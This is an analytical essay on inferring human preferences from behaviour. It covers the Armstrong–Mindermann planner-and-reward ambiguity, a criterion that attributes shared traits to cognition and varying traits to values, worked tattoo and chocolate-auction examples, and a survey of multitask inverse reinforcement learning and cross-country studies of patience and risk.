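# Telling shared human values apart from shared human cognition

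## Planners, rewards and the rule that sorts them by what varies

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want by watching what they do. Economists use it to predict how buyers would respond to a new tax, and AI researchers use it to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down by hand. It is difficult because the same behavior can have more than one explanation. For example, everybody who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away. Maybe people want to avoid pain, and pulling away is a good way to do that. Or maybe the human nervous system just processes heat that way, regardless of what people want. Both accounts predict the same movement for every person at every stove, but a helper who believes the first will keep people away from burns, while a helper who believes the second might regard the flinch as a quirk that people would be better off without.

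Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this ambiguity an exact form. A person's policy, written π, is the full description of what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, is a numerical statement of how much the person wants each outcome or action; in their setup it gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it carries all of the person's skill, limits and biases. Feed the reward function to the planner and the policy comes out:

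p(R) = π

A decomposition of an observed policy is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it. In the stove example, one decomposition has an R that scores burns at −1 and a p that searches for high scores. Another has an R that doesn't score burns and a p with the withdrawal built in.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume an observer who knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and who knows how the environment works. So if two decompositions still look equally good to that observer, more observation can't help choose between them.

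Most working methods avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, one in econometrics and one in machine learning. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward. Even with that assumption, more than one reward function fits the same choices. An analyst can always get a perfect fit by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person picks it. Armstrong and Mindermann think this older kind of ambiguity is manageable. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, and the remaining ambiguity disappears if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. They study the case where the agent may not be optimal.

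### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that the person at the stove loves burns.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on an inferred reward. A policy's regret is the value it loses, under a given reward function, compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, which shows that any policy a machine follows has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function, and behaviour alone can never rule that reward function out.

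A planner that ignores its input seems contrived. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a less contrived example, an agent that presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and another press of X switches it back. The agent might want to press button 0, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing. All three interpretations fit the agent's complete algorithm.

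Some decompositions are available for any policy whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and there are three:

- **(p_π, 0).** The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. The hand leaves the stove, and the person wants nothing at all.
- **(p_g, R_π).** The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. R_π pays 1 for doing what π does in each state and 0 for anything else. The person's one desire is to do exactly what the person does.
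- **(−p_g, −R_π).** The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function has its sign reversed. The person hates pulling the hand away and unfailingly does the thing they hate.

The double negative works for any planner, not just the greedy one. For a planner p, −p is the planner that flips the sign of any reward function before passing it to p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two flips cancel. So whatever the sensible decomposition (p, R) of a person is, (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour but reverses everything the person wants.

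### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the sensible answer

Scientists often have more than one explanation that fits the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann make the surprising argument that this preference doesn't rule out the explanation that a person pursues everything they hate.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Applying a decomposition's planner to its reward function yields π and takes hardly any code, so no decomposition can be much simpler than π itself. A program for π also needs only a very short addition to produce a degenerate pair. The addition can be a planner that returns π for any input, or a reward function that gives 1 if the action matches π, together with a loop that finds the largest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant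 of the minimum complexity. The size of that constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0, so the result holds for languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R).

None of that shows that the sensible decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label the conclusion a conjecture. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to specify the size of that effect in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate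 than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as an error, and the same person's judgement of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. A decomposition has to settle all of this, and Armstrong and Mindermann think the policy doesn't contain the answers.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts running time as well as program length, the indifferent planner remains as simple as before, and the greedy pairs stay simple too if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex still allows a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and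 greedy in the rest. Rohin Shah, a researcher who introduced a repost of Armstrong's piece, was more cautious, noting that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every technique that machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still took it as a hint that those techniques would fail as well.

### The objection from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought the argument proved too much. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L the laws that unfold them, and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. C could be an empty void and L a law that reads "then E happens", or C could contain all of E and L could do nothing. Each solution is only a few lines longer than E. If such constructions show that simplicity can't separate wants from planning, they also show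 that it can't separate laws from initial conditions, which most philosophers of science would not accept.

He also challenged the conjecture. The sensible decomposition is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for π may use the sensible planner and reward function. If so, the degenerate pairs, which all contain π, would also contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer, so choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer.

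Armstrong replied that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and would be finished, whereas an observer with the same resources would know the policy π but still have to decide which parts of it are mistakes. He added that the sensible pair yields both the policy and an intricate map of how badly the person errs in each situation. It must therefore be longer than a program for the policy alone, unless some short procedure, which nobody has found, can extract the map from the policy.

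Kokotajlo's answer was that physicists do want the split between laws and initial conditions, because they want to know what would have happened if things had started differently. That seems right, and the absence of a known recipe is pretty weak evidence that none exists, so the conjecture remains unproven. But the analogy fails when the signs are reversed. A physicist who inverts the laws and inverts the initial conditions to match still gets the same predictions, as long as the two are used together. In preference inference, the usual plan is to discard the planner, including its mistakes, and give the reward function to something that plans better. A machine that received −R would try to cause burns. Simplicity is no reason to reject −R, since a program that minimises the cost need not be longer than one that maximises the reward. Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity would be insufficient,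 but he didn't think the paper had shown it.

### What has to come from outside the behaviour

Choosing between decompositions therefore requires something besides behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption. His post *Normative assumptions* defines one as any assumption that distinguishes between two pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy. Because the pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation of the person could supply the assumption. It concerns what counts as a value and what counts as an error. The definition is loose, and a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, lists quite different things that meet it, such as a prior probability over pairs or the assumption that people are fully rational.

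Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes a person bidding for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it sensible to bid one's true valuation. Some people prefer milk chocolate and some prefer dark. Before each sale the announcer mentions a random number, and the bid shifts towards it. The same bids could come from someone with a taste for one kind of chocolate and an anchoring bias, which is the natural reading, or from a perfectly rational bidder who *enjoys* naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. A further bias can reverse the apparent taste. If the word "sweet" pushes bids up and "sour" pushes them down, by as much as the gap between the two valuations, someone who prefers dark chocolate will bid like someone who prefers milk. Armstrong ends up with six combinations of bias and reward that all produce the same bids.

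Armstrong argues that further experiments, such as letting the bidder choose the number, can discriminate between candidates, but only if the experimenter already assumes a good deal, such as that people want more money and will remove a bias they have noticed. A commenter on his earlier post thought he could discard the reversed reward function because he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. This does rule it out if we assume that people mostly choose what they want. That assumption is a good one, but it is normative, and Armstrong answered that each such assumption removes some bad candidates and leaves a great many others.

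Later researchers are still bound by the theorem, but they choose their assumptions more deliberately. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner from data. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and found that they also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude more generally that a method must either assume how rewards turn into behaviour or learn it from data with known rewards.

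Ordinary people make these judgements all the time and often agree. Almost everyone who hears about anchoring calls it a bias rather than a human value. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong later proposed building on these shared assumptions by using the models that people have of one another. The rule discussed below is meant to require less than that.

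### The invariance criterion

The rule is to attribute whatever is the same across people to the planner and whatever differs between them to the reward. We call this the invariance criterion, and the people being compared the reference population.

The rule has two requirements. First, given the reference population's policies π₁, …, πₙ, the observer must find a single planner p and reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ such that p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ for every person i. Second, the reward functions may contain only what varies between people. If each one is written as Rᵢ = C + Dᵢ, where C is the part everybody shares and Dᵢ is the individual part, then C must be empty, and whatever behaviour it would have explained must be attributed to the planner.

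The demand for a single planner depends on the claim that people have similar minds but different tastes. Human brains are organized in much the same way, and most people psychologists test show the well-known biases. Tastes in food, work and company vary widely. How people read each other offers some indirect support for the claim. A commenter on Rohin Shah's survey *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggested that people infer one another's goals so well because each of them simulates the other on very similar hardware, and that they do noticeably worse with someone whose brain works unusually. This is a hypothesis, not a finding, but it describes observers who assume that others share their planner and are usually right.

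Requiring a single planner for everyone rules out the indifferent planner as soon as two people behave differently, because that planner returns the same policy for every reward function. It doesn't rule out the greedy planner, which fits the entire population if each person's reward function is "do what this person does". Anchoring then appears as a fondness for recently mentioned numbers that everyone happens to share. Requiring rewards to contain only what varies between people removes this fondness from the rewards and makes it a feature of how people think.

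Reversing the signs still satisfies both demands. If p and R₁, …, Rₙ fit everyone, so do −p and −R₁, …, −Rₙ, and whatever varied before still varies. Shah and colleagues found the same problem with one planner across many tasks. If the planner could be any function, a lookup table could also map each person's reward function, however implausible, to that person's behaviour. So anyone who uses the criterion also has to assume that the planner is reasonably simple and that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it. The criterion is also a normative assumption, because it chooses between decompositions that predict the same behaviour, and that behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over another.

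The criterion's appeal is clearest in the cases it is meant to settle, where one person's conduct could reflect either a bias or a taste. In the chocolate auction, the announcer's number influences practically every bidder, but bidders differ over milk and dark chocolate. The criterion therefore assigns anchoring to the planner and the preference for dark chocolate to the reward, as nearly everybody would. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. From this case alone, the student might have misjudged the time or might enjoy the late nights. But people in general underestimate how long their work will take, so the criterion assigns that error to the planner. How much students care about publishing varies a great deal, so this student's level of concern goes to the reward. The observer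 can reach these verdicts without a list of human biases, which is a considerable advantage because nobody has a complete one.

Everybody pulls their hand away from a hot stove, so the same rule assigns the withdrawal to the planner, along with any universal dislike of pain. That may be correct for the reflex. It is much harder to accept for the dislike of pain, which most people would put near the top of any list of what human beings care about. The rule sorts traits only by whether they vary between people, and nearly everyone has both anchoring and a dislike of pain. It is therefore unclear whether differences between people can separate the values everyone holds from the thinking everyone does.

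## Why a value that everyone holds ends up in the planner

If everyone dislikes pain for its own sake, the invariance criterion classes that dislike as part of how people think, and no record of their choices can show that this is wrong. This follows from a few lines of algebra.

As before, everyone has the same planner p, and each person's reward function has a common part, now written S, and an individual part, Dᵢ. (Rewards may now be any numbers at all.)

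Rᵢ = S + Dᵢ

Now build another planner, p′, which adds S to whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would have done with the total:

p′(R) = p(R + S)

Feed p′ only the individual part of someone's reward, and the person's actual policy comes out:

p′(Dᵢ) = p(Dᵢ + S) = p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ

This is the shift. The common part has moved out of everyone's reward and into the planner, and nobody's behaviour has changed.

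The equality holds for every person, because p′ adds the same S for all of them. It also holds in every environment. A planner's choices depend on how the world responds to actions, so we could write the planner as p(R, M), where M is the environment, and define p′(R, M) as p(R + S, M). The two accounts then predict the same choices whatever M an experimenter sets up. They also agree however well or badly p plans, because p′ has any bias that p has, such as anchoring on irrelevant numbers.

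The original account, with planner p and rewards Rᵢ, and the shifted account both have one planner for everybody. The rewards share S in the original account but share nothing in the shifted one. The shifted account therefore fits the invariance criterion better whenever the rewards have a common part to move into the planner, whether that part is a bias or a value.

This shift sometimes gives the right answer. In Armstrong's chocolate auction, let p be the planner of the rational bidder who enjoys naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and let S be that enjoyment. Then p′ is the planner of someone with an anchoring bias, and the shift has replaced an odd preference with a familiar error. But the algebra is the same whatever S is, so if S is the badness of pain, the shift replaces a value with an error.

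### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have to choose between a tattoo, which hurts, and a painless transfer that washes off. Ignoring the pain, Ana values the tattoo at 9, Ben at 7 and Cleo at 4. The pain lowers that value by 6 for each of them, to 3 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −2 for Cleo. All three value the transfer at 2, so Ana gets the tattoo, and Ben and Cleo choose the transfer.

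In the rival account, nobody minds pain. The tattoo is worth 9 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo, but a quirk of human cognition makes them all subtract 6 from anything painful before picking the option with the highest number. Ana is left with 3, which is more than the alternative's 2, so she accepts. Ben is left with 1 and Cleo with −2, so both refuse. Offering them other painful things, or better alternatives, won't expose a difference between the two accounts, because the subtraction always has the same effect as minding the pain.

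The accounts lead to different outcomes once somebody acts on the rewards. A helper who believes the rival account will treat the subtraction as a mistake and maximise what remains. Since 9, 7 and 4 are all greater than 2, everyone gets a tattoo. By the original rewards, Ana is no worse off, but Ben gets 1 instead of 2 and Cleo gets −2 instead of 2. Their refusals won't make the helper reconsider, because the supposed quirk would also make them refuse.

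The rival account could also be true. The needle may barely hurt, and the 6 may be groundless dread. In that case, a helper who respects the refusals leaves Ben worse off by 5 and Cleo by 2, because they get transfers worth 2 instead of tattoos worth 7 and 4 to them. Ben and Cleo make the same choices under both accounts, so the helper can't tell from those choices which mistake to worry about.

Everyone also assigns the transfer a value of 2, so the criterion would move that value into the planner too, leaving the transfer with a reward of 0 for everybody. This doesn't help Ben or Cleo, because 7 and 4 exceed 0 by more than they exceed 2.

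### How much of the common part to move

Nothing requires an analyst to move the whole of S. For any number λ, define a planner that adds λS to its input, and leave the rest of S in the rewards:

p_λ(R) = p(R + λS), with rewards Dᵢ + (1 − λ)S

The planner's λS and the remaining (1 − λ)S always add up to S, so the behaviour is the same for every λ. In the tattoo example, the planner can subtract any part of the 6 while the rewards contain the rest.

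| Amount the planner subtracts for pain | Reward for the tattoo (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Who gets a tattoo from the helper | Loss by the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −2 | Ana | none |
| 3 | 6, 4, 1 | Ana and Ben | Ben 1 |
| 6 | 9, 7, 4 | all three | Ben 1, Cleo 4 |
| 12 | 15, 13, 10 | all three | Ben 1, Cleo 4 |

Every row fits all of the three people's choices. In the last row λ is 2, so people enjoy pain, at 6 apiece, and have a quirk strong enough to hide it. Ben is worse off once more than 1 of the 6 moves into the planner, and Cleo is worse off once more than 4 does.

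The invariance criterion selects the row with 6, because in that row the rewards no longer contain a shared attitude to pain. The criterion assigns all of a shared attitude to the planner whatever the data are, so this result isn't a discovery about Ana, Ben and Cleo. Many real aversions probably belong partly in the reward and partly in the planner. A person's fear of the dentist can be partly a sensible objection to being hurt and partly an exaggeration, but the criterion can't split a shared aversion this way.

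It isn't clear what "all of it" means. After the pain, the tattoo is worth 3, 1 and −2. An analyst can say that 6 of this is common only if they already know that pain is a separate ingredient. An analyst who works only with the totals might treat their average, about 0.67, as the common part. That would leave individual parts of about 2.33 for Ana, 0.33 for Ben and −2.67 for Cleo, with 0 for the transfer. A helper who maximised these would give tattoos to Ana and Ben but not to Cleo. So two analysts can both apply the criterion and agree about everyone's behaviour, but disagree about whether Cleo should get a tattoo.

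Armstrong measures the missing information in bits. Picking one of the six combinations in his chocolate auction takes log₂(6), or about 2.5, bits that the bids don't contain. If the cost of pain can be any whole number from 0 to 6, there are seven combinations, so picking one takes about 2.8 bits, and finer steps would require more. The criterion supplies the missing bits by stipulation.

### The same move inside learning machines

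Machine-learning researchers make similar shifts in practice, because it can be convenient to build a preference into the part of a system that chooses actions.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves one such equivalence. Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. To speed up learning, a trainer can add a bonus for moving towards promising states. If Φ rates how promising each state is and γ is the discount on future rewards, the bonus for going from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Wiewiora compared a learner that receives this bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts. The learners also choose each action with the same probability, as long as their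 choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, which is true of nearly all the usual methods. So an observer could not tell from the learner's behaviour whether the trainer had put the attraction to promising states in the reward or in the initial estimates.

Earlier work by Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this kind of bonus never changes which policy is best, so someone who misclassified it would still recommend the right actions. Misclassifying the penalty for pain does matter, because including that penalty changes Ben's best option from the tattoo to the transfer.

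Systems that learn many tasks provide a closer match. Their designers often give them a default policy, π₀, which contains whatever behaviour is useful across tasks, and penalise each task's own policy for straying from it. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the best policy for a task multiplies the default probability of each action by exp(Q), where Q is the value of the action for that task, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a one-off choice, Q is just the reward. If the default probabilities are proportional to exp(S) and the task's reward is D, the product is

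exp(S) × exp(D) = exp(S + D)

An agent with the default policy and the reward D therefore behaves just like an agent with no default and the reward S + D.

In the tattoo example, this amounts to assuming that people choose noisily, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in reward. A habit of avoiding pain would have everyone choose the tattoo about once for every 403 times they choose the transfer (e⁶ ≈ 403). Ana's own rewards of 9 and 2 multiply those odds by about 1,097 (e⁷). She ends up favouring the tattoo by about 2.7 to 1, exactly as she would with no habit and rewards of 3 and 2. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) likewise notes that a default policy effectively works as an extra reward during training.

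These systems use the same algebra as the invariance criterion, although they compare tasks rather than people. The engineers can put the common part in either the default policy or the task's reward because they run the two together. The choice would matter to somebody who wanted to extract the agent's goals and discard its habits.

### Does simplicity favour the planner?

One could reply that simplicity might still settle where a shared value belongs, even though it can't settle the general problem of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward. A dislike of pain is one fact about human beings, so it seems simpler to write it down once, in the planner that everybody shares, than to repeat it in every person's reward function.

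The reply sounds good when we put numbers on it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, describing S takes 200 bits, and describing each Dᵢ takes 300 bits. If every reward function contains its own copy of S, the rewards cost

1,000 × (200 + 300) = 500,000 bits

If S appears once, in the planner, the cost is

200 + 1,000 × 300 = 300,200 bits

The difference is 199,800 bits. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so this difference would be practically decisive.

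But an analyst can keep S in the rewards and still write it only once, at the top of the list of reward functions, followed by the thousand individual parts and a note that each person's reward is S plus their own entry. That also takes 300,200 bits, plus a few for the note. The version with S in the planner needs a similar note, saying that the planner adds S to its input, so it is no longer much shorter. The two descriptions are practically the same program, which computes p(S + Dᵢ) for each person, and they differ only in whether we call S part of the planner or part of the reward.

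The shortest program for the whole collection of reward functions would automatically encode the repeated part only once. We get 500,000 bits only if we measure each person's reward function separately and add up the lengths. An analyst could insist on counting that way, but then anything shared is counted once if it's in the planner and once per person if it's in the rewards. This is the invariance criterion expressed in bits, so it can't be an independent argument for the criterion.

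An analyst who counted only the length of the reward functions would get an even stranger result. The planner could contain S and all thousand individual parts, and each person's reward function could shrink to a ten-bit serial number that the planner uses to look up that person's part. The reward functions would then no longer describe what anyone wants.

A quirk in the planner can probably be cruder than a full preference, and therefore shorter, as with the reflex that pulls the hand away from heat. This doesn't support the reply, because people also ask for anaesthetic weeks before an operation and pay extra for the gentler dentist. To reproduce that behaviour, p′ has to contain all the information in S about which outcomes hurt and how much, and it has to plan ahead to avoid them as skilfully as p does, so it needs all 200 bits. A planner that contains a goal like this is suspect. One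 remedy, which needs its own defence, is to admit only content-neutral planners, which treat outcomes only by their reward.

If a description with one shared component is 199,800 bits shorter than a description without it, that is excellent evidence that people have something in common, but we can't tell from the difference in length whether what they share is a value.

### Reward models with a common part

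Since at least 2011, researchers have been building reward models that represent the common part only once, usually because they had too little data about each person or task and wanted to pool it.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each demonstration comes from someone with their own reward function, and that all these functions come from one unknown distribution. The method estimates the distribution and the individual reward functions together. The distribution's average acts as the common part of the rewards, and each demonstrator's departure from it as the individual part. In one experiment, the method was given a single 50-step demonstration of each of 20 simulated tasks with related rewards. It recovered better policies than an older model that assumed one reward function for everybody, and its advantage grew with the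 number of tasks.

The common part stays in the reward here because of an assumption about the planner. In the version with an explicit planner, demonstrators choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the actions' value, and the only part of the planner fitted to the data is a number, c, for how reliably they pick the better action. A single number for reliability can't represent a dislike of pain. This prevents a shared value from being mistaken for a shared bias, but it also means that a real bias everyone has, such as anchoring, can only be fitted as noise or as something people want.

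Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, used an explicit baseline r_b, an inherent reward for each state that they assumed a demonstrator changes as little as possible to suit each task. They searched for task rewards rᵢ that explain the behaviour, and penalised the difference between each rᵢ and r_b. The baseline is shared across one person's tasks rather than across a population, but the structure is the same. On simulated terrain where the true rewards were known, sharing the baseline made the learned rewards considerably more accurate, although one of the four penalties they tried did badly.

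They also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who tried to lean in the directions a physician called out. The learned rewards matched the requested directions poorly, with correlations from about −0.39 to 0.50. Presumably most of the patients wanted to follow the instructions and had trouble moving. But the method assumes a nearly rational planner and a body that moves as the patient intends, so any such trouble has to appear as a peculiar reward. This is the opposite of the mistake with Ben and Cleo, because here a limitation is mistaken for a want.

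The equation Rᵢ = S + Dᵢ appears almost unchanged in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020). Chen and colleagues model each demonstrator's reward as a shared task reward plus a weighted reward for that person's own style, and they tested the model on two simulated tasks and on table tennis with a real robot. Their introductory example is tennis, where all players try to win, but some like to rush the net after serving and others prefer to counterpunch. They call winning the goal, which is surely correct. The invariance criterion would put the desire to win in the planner, since every player has it, and leave only the styles as rewards. A coach who believed that would help each player rush the net or counterpunch as much as possible, regardless of whether it helped them win.

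The sensible label rests on the assumption that demonstrators care more about completing the task than about their style. That seems safe for tennis players whom a researcher has asked to play tennis, but it is much less obvious what the "task" of a whole human life would be.

More recent models keep the common part in the reward too. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) separates a "common-sense" reward, which applies whatever the task, from the reward for the task itself. The common-sense part covers *how* an agent should behave, as opposed to what it should do. The method learns this part as a reward that can then guide an agent through other tasks, even though it sounds much like a planner. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the rewards of N tasks out of k shared components, which means solving k computationally demanding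 equations instead of N. Stating common material once can therefore save computing time as well as length, without putting anything in the planner.

Other methods treat what demonstrators have in common as a constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits a reward into a task part and a residual, makes the task part explain as much as possible, and carries the residual over to new tasks. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns shared avoidance into a hard prohibition. Its demonstrators cross a small grid, ten times preferring grass and ten times preferring rocks, and never enter the water. The algorithm groups the routes by preference, then looks for unvisited squares whose removal makes all the observed routes more likely. It correctly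 marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that were merely out of everyone's way.

A prohibition is the extreme case of a common part, in which S is minus infinity on the forbidden squares and 0 elsewhere. In this experiment the water was impassable. If it had been passable but both kinds of traveller had hated getting wet, the routes could have been identical, and the algorithm would still have recorded a wall. This is harmless if the aim is to stay out of the water. But somebody who later found that there was no wall might conclude that nothing was stopping the travellers from swimming.

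The last model, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021), uses the same equation but reverses the labels. It describes each person's reward by a list of weights, wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* is the same for everyone and ηᵢ is random noise. The paper treats w* as the true value and ηᵢ as error. It supports this with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, just as fluent speakers still make slips. The invariance criterion would discard w* and keep ηᵢ.

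On this reading, the helper should respect the average of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's values. The tattoo is worth about 0.67 on average after the pain, and the transfer is worth 2, so the helper gives everybody a transfer. Ben and Cleo get what they wanted, and Ana loses 1. The invariance criterion causes a larger loss here, but only because of these particular numbers. There is no more reason to treat Ana's love of tattoos as a mistake than to treat Cleo's dislike of pain as one. Rawls's analogy is plausible for basic moral rules, but it doesn't work for tastes such as preferring milk or dark chocolate.

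Noothigattu and colleagues also found that the common part can be impossible to recover even when the planner is known. They assumed that everyone acts optimally on their own weights. They then constructed a choice between three actions in which one action is best according to w*, but the noise makes each action best for exactly a third of the population. A different w* makes another action best and still splits the population into equal thirds. An observer who knew exactly how people plan and watched infinitely many of them couldn't tell which w* they share.

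## Checking what people really share, and how the sample changes the answer

In the tattoo example, the needle counts as a loss of exactly 6 for each of Ana, Ben and Cleo, so it is easy to say what they have in common. Real people differ in how much pain they will put up with, how much they care about their standing and how long they will wait for money. Before applying the invariance criterion to real people, researchers have to find out which of these traits are common and decide how common a trait must be to count as shared.

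Suppose we already know which human traits are values and which are features of cognition. Either kind of trait can be the same in everybody or differ from person to person, so there are four cases.

| Kind of trait | Example | Where the criterion puts it | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Dislike of pain | Planner | No |
| Varying value | Preference for milk or dark chocolate | Reward | Yes |
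| Shared cognition | Anchoring on a number just heard | Planner | Yes |
| Varying cognition | Skill at comparing money now with money next year | Reward | No |

The criterion's overall accuracy depends on how many traits fall in each row. It will rarely be wrong if people think alike and want different things, but it will be wrong about nearly everything if they want much the same things and differ mainly in how well they think. The evidence on patience, risk, status and pain gives some idea of which case is closer to the truth.

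### Patience and attitudes to risk

Patience is hard to classify. Economists call it a time preference, which puts it among the things people want. Models for inferring rewards usually put it in the planner, which discounts future rewards and looks for the action with the highest total.

People's willingness to wait for a larger payment varies. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. Each person made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. Each answer determined the next offer, so the questions narrowed down the sum that would persuade that person to wait. People also rated their own willingness to wait. The questions about risk worked the same way, with a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a prize.

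Country accounted for 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9.0% of the variation in risk taking, and the rest was between people in the same country. Some of that remainder must be noise, because careless answers look just like unusual tastes, but noise probably doesn't explain most of it. The answers also fit how people live, since patient respondents were more likely to save and those who tolerated risk were more likely to be self-employed.

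The criterion therefore puts patience in the reward. Suppose Ana and Cleo want money equally, but a dollar next year counts for 95 cents with Ana and 80 cents with Cleo. Both can have $500 now or $550 in a year. Ana waits, because 0.95 × 550 = 522.50, and Cleo takes the $500, because 0.80 × 550 = 440. The criterion allows only one planner, so if that planner discounts at Ana's rate, the difference has to go into Cleo's reward function, which must value next year's dollar at 0.80/0.95, or about 84 cents. Cleo then appears to have a taste for money that arrives this year, and a helper who respects this taste will keep handing over the smaller sum. That is fine if Cleo needs the money now to pay rent, but not if Cleo chose the $500 without working out how much they would lose by not waiting.

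Some of the variation probably comes from differences in people's ability to do the arithmetic. Falk and colleagues asked respondents how good they were at maths, as a rough measure of cognitive skill, and found that those who rated themselves higher tended to be more patient and to take more risks. This is only a correlation, and patient people may have stuck with maths for longer. But if arithmetic ability explains even part of the link, the criterion counts a difference in calculating ability as a difference in what people want.

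Circumstances also affect these choices. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put similar choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries and found a particularly strong preference for immediate money in countries with hyperinflation. If prices double every year, $550 next year buys less than $500 today, so taking the $500 is neither impatient nor mistaken. An analyst who leaves inflation out of the description of the environment will wrongly attribute its effect to people's reward functions. Falk and colleagues told their respondents to assume that there was no inflation.

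These surveys need a scale that measures what people share as well as how they differ. Falk and colleagues set the world average for every preference to 0. This is convenient for comparing countries, but it subtracts whatever the whole world has in common, just as the shift does. A patience score of 0 means that someone is as patient as the average person, who could be very patient or very impatient. Ruggeri and colleagues used a score that keeps the common part. It runs from 0, for people who always wait for gains and never put off a payment, to 19, for people who always do the opposite. The average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. So the average person in every country discounts the future to some extent, and differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variance in scores.

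Ruggeri and colleagues also tested for five inconsistencies that economists regard as anomalies. In one of them, gain–loss asymmetry, people discount future gains more steeply than future losses. They would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but they would also rather *pay* $500 now than $550 in a year. Only 54% of participants showed even one anomaly, although all five appeared in every country, which might suggest shared cognition. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at about 40%, while only about 11% met a stricter test for another anomaly. Ruggeri and colleagues call discounting "globalizable (though not universal)", and that seems a fair description of the anomalies too, since each appears in every country but most people don't show it.

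Each test was short and used imaginary money, so it may have missed people who would have shown the anomaly with other sums. But an analyst who took the figures at face value would have to conclude that two people in five *want* to treat gains and losses differently.

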